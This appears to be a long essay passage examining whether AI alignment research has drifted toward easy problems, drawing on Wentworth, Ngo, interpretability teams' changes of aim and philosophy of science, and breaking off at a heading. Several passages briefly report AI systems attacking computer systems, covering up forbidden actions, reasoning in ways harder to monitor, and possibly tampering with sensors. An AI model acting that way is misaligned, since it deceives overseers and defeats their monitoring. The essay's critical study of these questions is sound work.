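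In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubt that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. They call the companies' plans for using that help "nebulous". They want many years of slowdown, which they think would probably need an international agreement because the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. They estimated that Anthropic's delay in training would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days.

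Lifland and his colleagues come closer to saying what a slowdown must achieve, because they want it to last until researchers know how to align superintelligent systems. They would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a deal with China. If the talks failed, they would resume research as slowly as they could without letting China win. One version of the deal is "AI 2040: Plan A", which Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia* describes as a policy pathway to delaying superintelligence. Governments that signed such a deal would still have to agree on a test of whether researchers had learned enough to end it, while some of them were losing money by waiting.

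## Has AI alignment research drifted toward what is easy to finish?

A slowdown in AI would help alignment researchers only if they spent the extra time on problems that matter, and John Wentworth doubts that most of them would. He had hoped that researchers would soon settle on a paradigm and then make much faster progress, but in his December 2024 postmortem on his own field, *The Field of AI Alignment*, he called that hope "basically dead" (Wentworth, 2024). He thought a paradigm was forming around the wrong problems and that most people in AI safety were working on what was easy, whether or not it could affect humanity's survival. He called this streetlighting, after the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see better there.

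Wentworth did not try to prove that the field had drifted. Researchers have many different reasons for thinking their work matters, and he said that answering them all would take hundreds of pages. He linked to earlier essays instead, and apologised for speculating about what other people were thinking. The postmortem therefore explains the drift but offers little to persuade someone who doubts that it happened.

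### Alice, Bob and Carol

Wentworth imagines two graduates, Alice and Bob, who each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice takes up "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge which is right. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, realises she is making no progress and moves to technical governance. Bob has some small results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him.

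Nobody in this story behaves badly. Alice is right that she is stuck, and if she had stayed, her funders would have been right to notice that she was producing nothing. Bob's results are easy to see, but it is hard to measure whether he has helped with any problem that is likely to matter, and Wentworth thinks he has not. The earlier calculation about hard and easy problems describes the same process.

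Wentworth acknowledges that this process would favour easy problems even if they were the right ones to work on, so the story can't show that Bob is wasting his time. But if people stay wherever they can get results, debate would attract researchers whether or not it was useful, so its popularity isn't evidence of its value.

Carol, another imaginary newcomer, starts on the same problem as Alice. She notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to watch it. People might then never discover the failure, so they could not learn from it or train the system to avoid it. Carol wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors, but she sees nowhere to begin and turns back to something easier within seconds. Wentworth calls this "flinching away".

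Carol finds her reasons afterwards. She may say that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, that the easier version is a useful step, or that her work is for near-term AI systems, which can then solve the rest. According to Wentworth, most often she doesn't think about it, because her friends treat the work as useful. He expects that if someone argued her out of one reason, she would soon give another.

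As partial support, Wentworth mentions a workshop in which people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You on their first attempt. Participants apparently kept making a simplifying assumption and then insisting that the level was impossible without it. Because every level has a solution, the players could find out that they were wrong, but an alignment researcher who calls a problem impossible may be right.

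Flinching is also hard to tell apart from good judgement. Someone who left a hard problem for sound reasons would act as Carol does and say much the same things. Her third reason is roughly the plan that part of the field shared in 2024, and its supporters had argued for it openly. If Wentworth treats every defence as a rationalisation, no defence can count against him. A reviewer who later reread the postmortem called this "armchair psychologizing" and thought the piece did more harm than good. Another reviewer found the account of flinching insightful, but objected to treating alignment as one big problem to solve rather than something to understand.

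### Companies and recruits

Selection can also work on ideas. Wentworth describes the head of an AI company, whom he calls Sam. Sam wants to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, but he also needs a safety strategy. He consults two experts. Eliezer thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Paul's views, loosely read, could allow it. Sam adopts Paul's views, and as they spread through the company, they become even more favorable to racing than Paul is. The result is the same whether Sam is cynical or sincerely worried. Even the hostile reviewer agreed that people at AI companies have real incentives to believe that alignment is easy.

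Wentworth mainly blames recruitment, though. Many newcomers arrived through student clubs connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. He thinks these clubs mostly attracted typical science and engineering undergraduates, who lacked the technical knowledge to see a way into the hardest problems. He thinks that takes about the knowledge of a physicist with a doctorate, although he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He has tried training people and doubts that training can replace years of study. He would rather recruit physicists and have them form a mostly separate community, and he cites the people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, as examples of who he means.

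The hostile reviewer replied that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people at MATS, a well-known training programme. People connected with ILIAD were divided over the postmortem, and one of them, Alexander Oldenziel, complained that Wentworth had not tried to understand the work he was criticising. The reviewer suspected that most of the piece reflected Wentworth's taste, since he likes approaches that resemble physics and the average alignment researcher doesn't.

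A community of physicists would presumably also keep working on problems that physicists can make progress on, and its members would admire one another for solving them. That would help only if the hard parts of alignment happened to be the parts that suit physicists.

### When the easy problem is the right one

The reviewer's main objection was that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritising. Adding people to a problem, however important, is of little use when nobody knows how to attack it. Wentworth agrees that Alice was right about her lack of progress.

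An easy problem can also be a step toward a hard one. Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on supervising AI systems at tasks people struggle to check, made this point in a discussion under a later essay by Richard Ngo. Suppose researchers had gone straight to debate without first studying simpler training on human judgements, and debate had seemed to work. They would not have known whether the arguments had helped or whether the human judgements alone explained the result. Marks thinks skipping the simple version almost always backfires, but this justifies working on easy problems only if someone then takes the next step.

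People in the same discussion disagreed about how much safety researchers add by working on problems that everyone can see. One commenter, drawing on an argument by the researcher Wei Dai, pointed out that companies already have commercial reasons to fix such problems, so safety researchers might do more good by spending the years beforehand on problems that are hard even to recognise. Another replied that a company may start working on a problem long before it is obvious enough for the whole world to stop and wait for a solution, so extra work on it could still matter, but agreed that people who work on visible problems have less effect than they expect.

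Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued that most work in many fields is bad, partly because of incentives, but that a few people do good work anyway. If so, Wentworth is holding alignment to an unusually high standard. The number of people working on hard problems may also matter more than their share of the field. If a field grows from 200 people to 1,000 while that share falls from 20 to 8 percent, the number doubles from 40 to 80. The hostile reviewer pointed out that the field was growing every year, including many of its theoretical approaches. Growth is less reassuring if those 80 people have to compete for grants with 920 others who can show results sooner.

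Jan Kulveit, who works with the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, has described this kind of competition from experience. At a retreat in early 2023, he and his colleagues discussed several obvious ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them somewhere to write out their thinking. They thought publicising these ideas would be harmful, so they wrote nothing about them and went back to the theory of agents made up of other agents. Kulveit thinks that if they had pursued the ideas, the group might have grown and its members become richer and better known. Instead it had trouble keeping people and raising money. "You get ~zero credit for steps not taken", he wrote. The group has been growing reasonably fast since its funding increased in 2026.

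Another commenter said that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, took up AI control (preventing AI systems from doing serious harm even if they have the wrong goals) for reasons that depended on its own strengths and the state of the field. Many junior researchers followed without understanding those reasons, and the commenter thought a lot of their work was wasted. Small grants and training programmes encouraged them to start building something on the third day, when they might have done better to read and think for six weeks. These are two people's impressions, but in both cases a short deadline or a funder's need for visible output led to the drift toward easier work that Wentworth describes, even without anyone flinching from the hard problems.

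### Ngo's different charge

Wentworth complains that researchers achieved too little. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, thinks they achieved a great deal, but that their work mostly helped people who wanted to build more powerful AI. He argues this mainly in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (Ngo, 2026), the second in a series of retrospectives he began that year. "Pessimization" is his word for producing the opposite of what you say you want.

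According to Ngo, the field planned to advance alignment faster than AI capabilities. He thinks people could use this plan to justify almost anything by saying that a project would eventually help alignment, that someone else would do it anyway, or that progress now would prevent a more dangerous jump later. Each claim depends on a guess about what would otherwise have happened, and people can usually find a guess that suits them. Ngo also thinks researchers were too afraid of powerful colleagues, and too determined to be charitable, to point out when someone was doing this.

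The plan did name a goal, but checking whether one thing is growing faster than another requires measuring both. The field had no agreed measure of alignment, so its members could not tell whether the plan was working.

Ngo's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike had each proposed a more ambitious way to supervise AI systems at tasks too hard for people to judge directly. They regarded RLHF as a first step toward such methods. Ngo says that the next step, to a first approximation, never came. Meanwhile the three leading AI companies all built large language models and trained them with RLHF, and at each company people gave safety reasons for the work:

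| Work | Safety reason, as Ngo recounts it | What it led to |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI | Researchers needed models strong enough to discuss human values | Much more capable language models |
| WebGPT at OpenAI | Models that can look things up will be more honest | ChatGPT, which reused much of its code |
| Sparrow at DeepMind | Human judgements would improve a chatbot's alignment | Methods that were important for Gemini |
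| Anthropic's first assistant | Researchers could study alignment directly on a capable assistant | Claude |

Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had not expected RLHF to work so well, and later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Ngo finds it especially odd that Anthropic's researchers were creating the assistant in order to have something to align.

In the passages Ngo quotes, Christiano defends his work on RLHF by arguing that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. Ngo responds with an earlier OpenAI result, in which people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of a 175-billion-parameter model trained on examples (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model). Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the small model had probably learned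 to please the particular people judging the answers. Ngo accepted that this might make RLHF's real advantage much smaller, but still found it suspicious that Christiano had not discussed the result.

Christiano also argued that if RLHF had been avoided, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they realised their mistake. People in the field call such stored-up progress an overhang. Ngo objects that safety researchers used this argument to speed up algorithms, investment and public interest in AI, until hardly anything was left that could slow progress later.

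One commenter defended a more careful version. Earlier progress brings dangerous systems sooner, but fewer computer chips exist then, so each further improvement takes longer. This gives people more time while AI is close to dangerous, when research and regulation may be most useful. The argument makes sense as long as impressive early systems don't persuade investors to pay for more chips, though the commenter admitted they might.

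Other readers corrected Ngo's history. One pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of Christiano's approach, had welcomed a follow-up paper on RLHF because its researchers had measured how far they could push the method before it broke down. Ngo said this moved him somewhat toward thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that looked bad only in hindsight. After learning that an important paper on how models improve with size had stayed unpublished for about six months, he also withdrew his claim that Dario Amodei had been unwilling to hold it back. Ngo relies heavily on memory and on his reading of other people's motives, so his account may well need further corrections.

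### What would have happened otherwise?

Several commenters thought Ngo had skipped the most important comparison, between the harm of speeding up AI and the benefits of the work he criticises. Many of the people doing that work had accepted the harm but thought the benefits outweighed it, so he would have to estimate both to show that they were wrong. He replied that nobody can estimate such things reliably, and that he was mainly worried about trusting people who reason this way.

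The answer also depends on what one compares the field with. Suppose that companies would do one unit of useful alignment work a year without any safety researchers, and would take 20 years to build dangerous AI. Safety researchers who divide their time between alignment and capabilities add two units a year, but bring the danger forward by five years. If they worked only on alignment, they would add three units a year and leave the date alone:

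| | Years until AI is dangerous | Alignment work per year | Total by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety researchers | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Safety researchers who also advance AI | 15 | 3 | 45 |
| Safety researchers who work only on alignment | 20 | 4 | 80 |

In this example, the researchers more than double the amount of alignment work done before AI becomes dangerous, but do much less than they could have. Two of the commenters took roughly these positions. One thought it implausible that the field had left alignment worse off at a given level of AI than if it had never existed. The other agreed, but thought the field might have done better if its members had stayed out of capabilities work.

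The example assumes that a year of alignment work is equally useful whenever it happens. If researchers can learn little until they have powerful models to study, the early years are less useful and the loss from moving faster is smaller.

Marks said he would have made many of the same decisions as Christiano, so he would want to change course if those decisions had made things worse. He wasn't convinced that they had. Today's models could cause a lot of havoc and mostly don't, and they write out much of their reasoning where people can read it. Ngo thinks most of this was luck, and Marks agreed that luck played a large part. Marks compared himself to an engineer who improves the aim of weapons to spare civilians, knowing that this also helps the army fight. He would be happy for every AI developer to have research that was really about safety. He said he had been publishing less of his own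 work, partly because some of it also makes models more commercially valuable.

Ngo believes the field is making the same mistake again. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes a list from his first retrospective that includes alignment research closely resembling capabilities work, "especially building automated alignment researchers". A model that is better at alignment research will probably be better at other AI research too. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much of the improvement goes into safety, and nobody has agreed on how to measure that either.

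### Do safety scores measure safety?

One contributor to the discussion had helped with *Safetywashing*, a study that tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. It found that scores on about half of the benchmarks it covered were highly correlated with models' general capabilities. These included benchmarks of how well a model's answers match human preferences, which is what RLHF improves. A company could raise its scores on these benchmarks just by building a more capable model, and then report the result as progress on safety.

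This is better evidence that the line between alignment and capabilities has blurred than anyone's recollections are. But a correlated benchmark may still measure something worth having. For example, a model that understands instructions better will make fewer harmful mistakes. The correlation only means that a higher score is poor evidence that safety researchers in particular achieved anything. An uncorrelated benchmark could also measure something irrelevant. *Safetywashing* recommended that researchers report the correlation for each benchmark, which would at least make it harder to count the same progress twice. One reader asked for results from 2025 and 2026 models, which would show whether the problem has got better or worse.

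Other signs of progress are mostly expert opinions, and they conflict. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. *How hard a problem is alignment* compares the effort needed with that for steam engines and the Apollo programme, and guesses that the work is 10 to 20 percent done and not on course to finish in time.

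If Garriga-Alonso is right, much of what Wentworth dismissed as streetlighting was the work that mattered. But if the hard problems appear only in far more capable systems, good behaviour from today's models is much weaker evidence of progress. Cancer researchers who disagreed about progress could at least check death records, but Ngo points out that AI developers have no solid signal of how close a system is to taking control, so they could keep believing their plan was working until it failed.

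### Interpretability changes its aim

In interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, it can be hard to tell drift from a sensible change of priorities. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks fully by breaking them down into understandable parts and describing how those parts work together. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had changed over the past year. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it continues some basic science.

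Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems that bear directly on whether AGI goes well, choosing those where its skills gave it an advantage. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda recommended working on tasks that stand in for important safety problems and that researchers can test on today's models. One example that influenced him was Anthropic's use of interpretability to study whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 realised it was being tested.

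This looks a lot like the story of Alice and Bob. A complete explanation proved very difficult, and two teams turned to work that could show results sooner. Both belong to companies that sell AI models and need to monitor them now. If the teams hire mainly for short projects, newcomers will learn to do those, and fewer people may be able to return to the original problem.

But Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to ease. Safety researchers have relied on reading what models write as they reason, and models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators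 want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so, and interpretability researchers are well placed to find out. The new work is both easier to finish and more urgent, so the change of aim alone can't show which reason mattered more.

The old aim also had weaknesses. Someone could explain a network completely without making anyone safer. Marks said that many interpretability researchers consider their own field unhealthy and full of illusory progress, and he thinks practical uses help to separate real insights from imaginary ones. Ngo admires some of Anthropic's early work on how networks compute but does not praise the typical interpretability paper. If Marks is right, researchers could most easily have drifted without noticing while working on the long-term project, because they had few ways to find out that an explanation was wrong or useless.

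Practical tests can mislead people too. When Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview, it found internal activity associated with concealed or deceptive actions as the model wrote a line that set off a cyberattack. But a commenter on Ngo's essay offered to bet $90 against $10 that, 30 years from now, experts will agree that no method of this period came close to tracking deception reliably. They thought current tools mostly notice when a model is explicitly thinking about deceiving someone, and could miss a model that had deceived itself. A team that counted only the deceptions it caught would be measuring the easiest ones to catch.

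A fairer test would include the faults that researchers miss. One group could hide faults in a model and ask another to find them, then repeat the exercise with each more capable model. If the second group kept finding a high share of the faults, the practical work would be keeping up with the models' capabilities. If the share fell, the teams would have an early warning that they had left something important unsolved.

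Even then, the value of the change would depend on the end state. If the plan is for each generation of safe AI systems to help build the next, tools that work for the coming 18 months may be what people need, provided someone keeps replacing them in time. But if people will one day have to trust a system far more capable than any they have been able to test, a long series of 18-month projects might never produce the understanding required. Researchers elsewhere could continue the older project in case it is needed, but without the same access to the most advanced models.

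## Could agreeing on an end state do harm?

Researchers who continue an older project in case people need it later protect their field against a mistake that everyone else may be making. That protection could disappear if the whole field agreed on what success would be and how to reach it. Some critics go further and argue that nobody knows enough to choose an end state for research.

### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

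In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that scientists who choose their own problems already coordinate their work, and do it better than any planner could. He contrasted them with people shelling peas, who would shell just as many in separate rooms. Isolated scientists would soon run out of good problems, because new problems come from other people's results.

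He illustrated this with a very large jigsaw puzzle that people want to finish as quickly as possible. If they divide up the pieces and work separately, few of the pieces in any pile will fit together. If everyone gets a complete copy of the puzzle, the team will do little better than its best member. The team will finish much faster if everyone works on one puzzle in full view of the others. Whenever someone fits a piece, the rest can look for pieces that now have a place. A manager who directed every move would limit the team to whatever one person could notice.

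Polanyi thought the same was true of science, because nobody knows in advance what the finished picture will look like. In January 1945 he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme about practical uses for Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Einstein could not have had the bomb in mind when he began, since it depended on a dozen or more major discoveries that nobody had yet made.

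The story is good evidence that nobody could have chosen to work on relativity for its uses. But the people who built the bomb worked for a government project with a definite goal. Polanyi accepted that scientists might willingly turn to public tasks in an emergency, and he left the large amount of research in industrial and government laboratories out of his argument. He was mainly defending university science, so his argument hardly applies to fields that exist to bring about a particular result.

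Polanyi also described how scientists judge one another's work without a common goal. Nobody understands more than a small part of science, but each scientist can judge some neighbouring work, and the areas that different scientists can judge overlap. He thought these overlaps form long chains that lead even astronomers and doctors to apply similar standards. If he was right, researchers who lack an agreed end state don't have to judge work by counting papers.

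Polanyi's standards for judging research were plausibility, originality and scientific value, by which he meant accuracy, importance to the rest of science and the interest of the subject. Under these standards, a study gets no extra credit for the lives it could save. He also advised scientists to choose problems that were neither too easy nor too hard for them. This is sensible advice for one person, but if everyone follows it, nobody will attempt a problem that is too hard for everyone, however much depends on solving it.

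Polanyi's evidence against central planning was thin. In 1945 the committee that distributed government grants to British universities asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped compile the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. The chemists recommended a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody ever mentioned this to Polanyi at Manchester, where he was professor of physical chemistry. He took the episode as proof that a central authority can't improve on scientists' own choices. But the Society was only trying to balance subjects against one another, and Polanyi had thought the exercise pointless from the start. We can learn little from it about planning backward from a goal such as zero cases of smallpox.

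### What the puzzle leaves out

The aim in Polanyi's puzzle is to finish the whole picture quickly. Every piece counts equally, and the order doesn't matter. But a field with an outside goal may need one part much more than the rest, and a field with a deadline may need that part before the puzzle is complete.

Suppose a puzzle has 1,000 pieces, and the helpers urgently need to see a face that takes up 50 of them. If they fit pieces in a random order and run out of time after 900, someone counting pieces would say the work was 90 percent done, but the chance that the face is complete is less than 1 in 200. If the face is also the hardest part, they will probably leave it until last.

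The helpers could avoid this without a manager. If they all knew about the face, they could look for its pieces first and still respond to one another's moves as Polanyi recommended, with each step taken by whoever saw it first.

The puzzle also makes success easy to recognise, because a piece either fits or it doesn't. Even a skilled team might not know whether Kuhn's jigsaw of mixed pieces could form a picture.

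### When half the field should work on the worse approach

Agreement can also do harm when everyone wants the same thing. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) imagined a community of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or guess and build models. They all agree that X-rays give each chemist a better chance, so they all use them. But only model-building can reveal this structure, so they have not found it.

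A simpler example shows what they lose. Suppose a field has 100 people who share a goal. Approach A has a 60 percent chance of working and approach B has a 30 percent chance, and 50 people are enough to give either its full chance. If everyone works on A, the chance of success is 60 percent. If half of them work on B and the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

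1 − (0.4 × 0.7) = 0.72

Nobody has to doubt that A is better. The second 50 people would add nothing to A, so the field gains by moving them to B. How much it gains depends on how the approaches are related:

| Relation between A and B | All 100 people on A | 50 people on each |
|---|---|---|
| They succeed or fail independently | 60% | 72% |
| They can't both work | 60% | 90% |
| B works only if A does | 60% | 60% |

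A field could have many approaches but little protection against failure if they all relied on the same assumption. Dividing researchers between approaches could also be a mistake in a small field. If two approaches each needed 80 people, splitting 100 evenly would leave both short.

Kitcher worked out the best division for cases where each extra person adds a little less than the one before. If *N* people are available, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two methods' chances with unlimited effort, and *k* measures how quickly they respond to extra people, the number who should use the better method is

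*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

For simplicity, he assumed that the methods can't both work. Suppose there are 100 people, A has a 60 percent chance, B has a 30 percent chance, and *k* is 0.05. Then 57 people should work on A and 43 on B. That split gives an 83 percent chance of success, against 60 percent if everyone works on A. If there are fewer than 14 people, they should all work on A.

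### Who would volunteer for approach B?

A researcher who chooses the better approach will always choose A. Kitcher pointed out that less noble motives could help, because someone who wants a prize may prefer B, where fewer people are competing for it. Suppose 30 people are enough for either approach, and each approach has its own prize, which goes to a random member of the team if the approach works. With 67 people on A and 33 on B, everyone has about a 0.9 percent chance of winning. Nobody gains by switching, and both approaches have enough people.

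This stops working if each approach needs 50 people. With an even split, each person on A has a 1.2 percent chance of a prize, and each person on B has a 0.6 percent chance. Ambitious people will leave B until it is too small to succeed, although the field would be better off if they stayed. Kitcher found similar problems in large communities, where one person who switches to a neglected method may achieve nothing. He suggested that heads of laboratories could help by moving whole groups.

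People who cared mainly about the result would have a reason to stay on B, because they would know that the field's chance of success would drop from 72 to 60 percent if their team fell apart. Agreeing on a goal can therefore help a field keep pursuing several methods.

Agreeing on the path to the end state is more dangerous, because people who all accept the same path may well all choose A. The speech recognition researchers who copied whichever system had just scored best took a similar risk. Kitcher's argument is a good reason for a shared model to leave the path open or include more than one.

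His examples also assume that researchers will recognise a correct answer and roughly know each method's chances of success. AI alignment researchers may be able to do neither. If two groups announced different solutions, other researchers might be unable to tell whether either was right. Trying several approaches would then be less useful, because the field couldn't benefit from a correct solution it didn't recognise.

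### When researchers hear too much too soon

Researchers can also lose a good approach by listening to one another. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Kevin Zollman gives an example of four medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only two test the new one.

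The new treatment is better, but both tests go slightly against it. Each result was one and a half times as likely if the treatment was worse than if it was better. When all four researchers hear about both results, even the most optimistic gives the new treatment only a 46 percent chance of being better. They all return to the old treatment, which teaches them nothing about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of two such misleading results was 16 percent. If the optimist had known only about her own test, she would still have been about 56 percent confident in the new treatment and would have kept testing it.

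Zollman then simulated larger groups with different patterns of communication. Groups in which everyone shared results with everyone else learned quickly. Groups arranged in a ring, where each person heard only from two neighbours, learned more slowly but were more likely to choose the better treatment. In one rerun of the model with ten researchers, the ring succeeded 97 percent of the time and the fully connected group 89 percent. In a ring, a run of misleading results affects only a few people at first, and the others may collect enough good results to correct the error.

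Later work showed that this benefit depends on the problem being very hard. In the original simulations, the old treatment worked 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, tested a much wider range of conditions. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and disappeared by 52.5 percent.

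Larger groups also had less to gain from sharing less, because more people were collecting evidence. With the original tiny difference between treatments and 100 researchers, the ring always succeeded and the fully connected group succeeded 99.12 percent of the time. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds to settle on an answer, compared with 20 for the fully connected group. A field with a deadline would be unlikely to accept that delay to improve its success rate by less than one percentage point. It could also reduce the danger by collecting more evidence before anyone changed their mind, since Rosenstock and colleagues found that the ring helped most when each round produced little data.

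### Did it happen with stomach ulcers?

Philosophers have usually illustrated the danger with the history of stomach ulcers. In 1954 a leading American specialist, Eddy Palmer, reported that he had examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomach linings, but his staining method was unsuitable for detecting the relevant kind. According to the standard story, his report persuaded researchers to drop the idea that bacteria caused ulcers and concentrate on stomach acid. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium was the main cause.

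Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked this by searching English-language papers from the decade before Palmer's report. They found that research on the bacterial theory had already almost stopped, so Palmer could not have ended it. One search found only ten papers on ulcers that mentioned bacteria, and most of those were about something else, such as infections after an ulcer had burst.

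The bacterial theory had lost support for several other reasons. Early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not reproduce their results. From the 1940s, surgeons could also treat ulcers quite effectively by cutting the nerve that controls acid production. Doctors shared the sensible goal of helping patients with ulcers, and the acid theory gave them a treatment with visible benefits, but for decades hardly anyone looked for the main cause.

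Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find a better example. When a theory runs into trouble, scientists usually split into camps rather than all abandoning it. If many people read a mistaken study, someone is also more likely to notice the mistake. These points make it less likely that open communication often ruins good ideas, but they don't rule it out.

The more general point about variety has held up better. In the review *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) concludes that groups do better on hard problems if their members try different things for a while, but that this matters little on easy ones. This fits several experiments with people in artificial networks, in which groups sometimes found better solutions when members could see less of one another's work.

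Keeping people apart also has drawbacks, because they take longer to agree and may stop trusting one another. Wu and O'Connor (2022) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that methods for keeping a community diverse can also stop it from adopting a successful theory quickly.

These simulated researchers all want the better treatment and agree on what "better" means. A community that disagreed about that would have a different problem. These models therefore support variety in method, but they don't show that a field benefits from having several end states.

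### Is alignment a problem to solve or a science to develop?

Two objections from within AI safety are about the goal itself. A reviewer of Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* objected to the assumption that researchers should backchain, or choose their work by reasoning backward from the end state. The reviewer thought that people with good enough research taste could do excellent work by following their curiosity. The reviewer also found it somewhat counterproductive even to call alignment a field for solving one big problem, and thought its members would do better to aim for a deep scientific understanding.

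This is close to Polanyi's position, and it is strongest when people understand little about the problem. Reasoning backward only works if someone can tell what the end state requires. A physicist in 1900 who wanted to release energy from atoms would have had little reason to work on the puzzles that led Einstein to relativity. If alignment researchers understand AI about as poorly, their lists of necessary steps may be mostly wrong. Agreeing on such a list could then lead them to exclude the work the field needed most.

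But the objection depends on how good people's taste is and where they got it. If a field has drifted, its members' curiosity may have drifted too, and they will enjoy the problems that have become fashionable. Polanyi's scientists also had as long as they needed. Forty years passed between Einstein's theory and the bomb, and many alignment researchers don't expect to have that long.

People can also combine curiosity-driven research with an agreed end state. Someone who studied out of curiosity whether animals carried smallpox would have helped the eradication campaign. Officials with a clear end state in mind could have recognised the value of the answer, even if they had not thought to ask the question.

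### Could an exact definition leave something out?

An organiser of an AI safety fellowship in Sydney has argued that people in the field should not try to agree on the exact bounds of the problem. The organiser thought agreement would probably do more harm than good, because people could more easily neglect entirely some value or danger they would later wish they had dealt with. Participants at a retreat on a related topic had spent a long time trying to define the problem and failed because they had different ideas of what it was. The organiser proposed accepting definitions that were close enough and getting on with the work.

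Suppose 95 of 100 researchers think a certain danger is imaginary and the other five work on it. If the field adopts an official definition of success that excludes this danger, those five may lose their funding. That would free them for other work if the majority is right, but leave nobody prepared if the danger is real. Even the smallpox campaign's excellent test of success left out the virus kept in laboratories.

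Leaving people to choose for themselves can also produce gaps. If each of 100 researchers has a 1 percent chance of choosing to work on a particular unfashionable danger, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them will. The organiser also recognised that everyone may wrongly believe someone else has a problem covered. The proposed answer was for a few people to take responsibility for the whole problem and look for gaps, while the rest each do one thing well and are honest about what they have not covered. Those few would need at least a rough idea of success to know what counted as a gap.

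How much agreement a field needs also depends on whether partial work is useful. People in the field compare some problems to a wall, which gets better with every brick, and others to a bridge, which is useless until it is finished. Loose agreement is probably enough for a wall. People building a bridge from both banks need to agree on where the two halves will meet, though they can want the bridge for different reasons.

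People can share an end state without agreeing on its exact bounds. For example, two people can agree that they want no more deaths from smallpox without settling whether a death from a laboratory accident counts. The objection is therefore most convincing against definitions that funders use to decide who belongs to the field, and less convincing against a broad goal that people can revise when someone points out an omission.

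### If every project named its own end state

People who worry about drift could accept most of these objections and ask only that each project say which end state it serves, how its work could help, and what would show that it was failing. The whole field would not have to share one model of success. A group preparing an AI treaty and a group building obedient AI systems would give different answers, and both could continue.

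Having each project name its own end state might still prevent some drift, because evaluators would have something to judge besides the number of papers. Reviewers who prefer a different end state could at least ask whether the work would help if the project's own account were right. Researchers who follow their curiosity could say what they hope to explain and what they would then be able to predict. A minority could keep working on a danger that others dismiss, provided some funder was willing to judge the work by the end state it names.

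But people who retreat to this position give up the claim that a field needs a *shared* model. Pfeffer welcomed some variety in method but wanted people to share goals, and this position doesn't require shared goals either. They would have to accept that a field can be healthy while its members want different things, and that there may be no answer to whether the field as a whole is getting closer to success.

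They would also bring back part of the original problem. A funder who can afford only one project may have to choose between the treaty and the obedient systems. Each could look excellent by its own standard, but neither standard would help the funder compare them. The funder might then choose the group with more publications.

Naming an end state is also easy. If funders require one, applicants will write one, much as researchers at the leading AI companies could usually give a safety reason for making models more capable. The requirement would help only if someone compared the work with the applicants' promises a few years later and was willing to stop funding it.

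Naming end states would not make them compatible. A group racing to build advanced AI and a group trying to stop the race might never agree on what success is, but they would still need to agree on which methods are off limits to both.

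## What has been proposed to give a research community direction, and does it work?

Researchers can choose their work with an end state in mind without waiting for funders or colleagues to agree on one. Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent thirty years at Bell Labs, thought most scientists never seriously ask whether their work matters.

### Hamming's question

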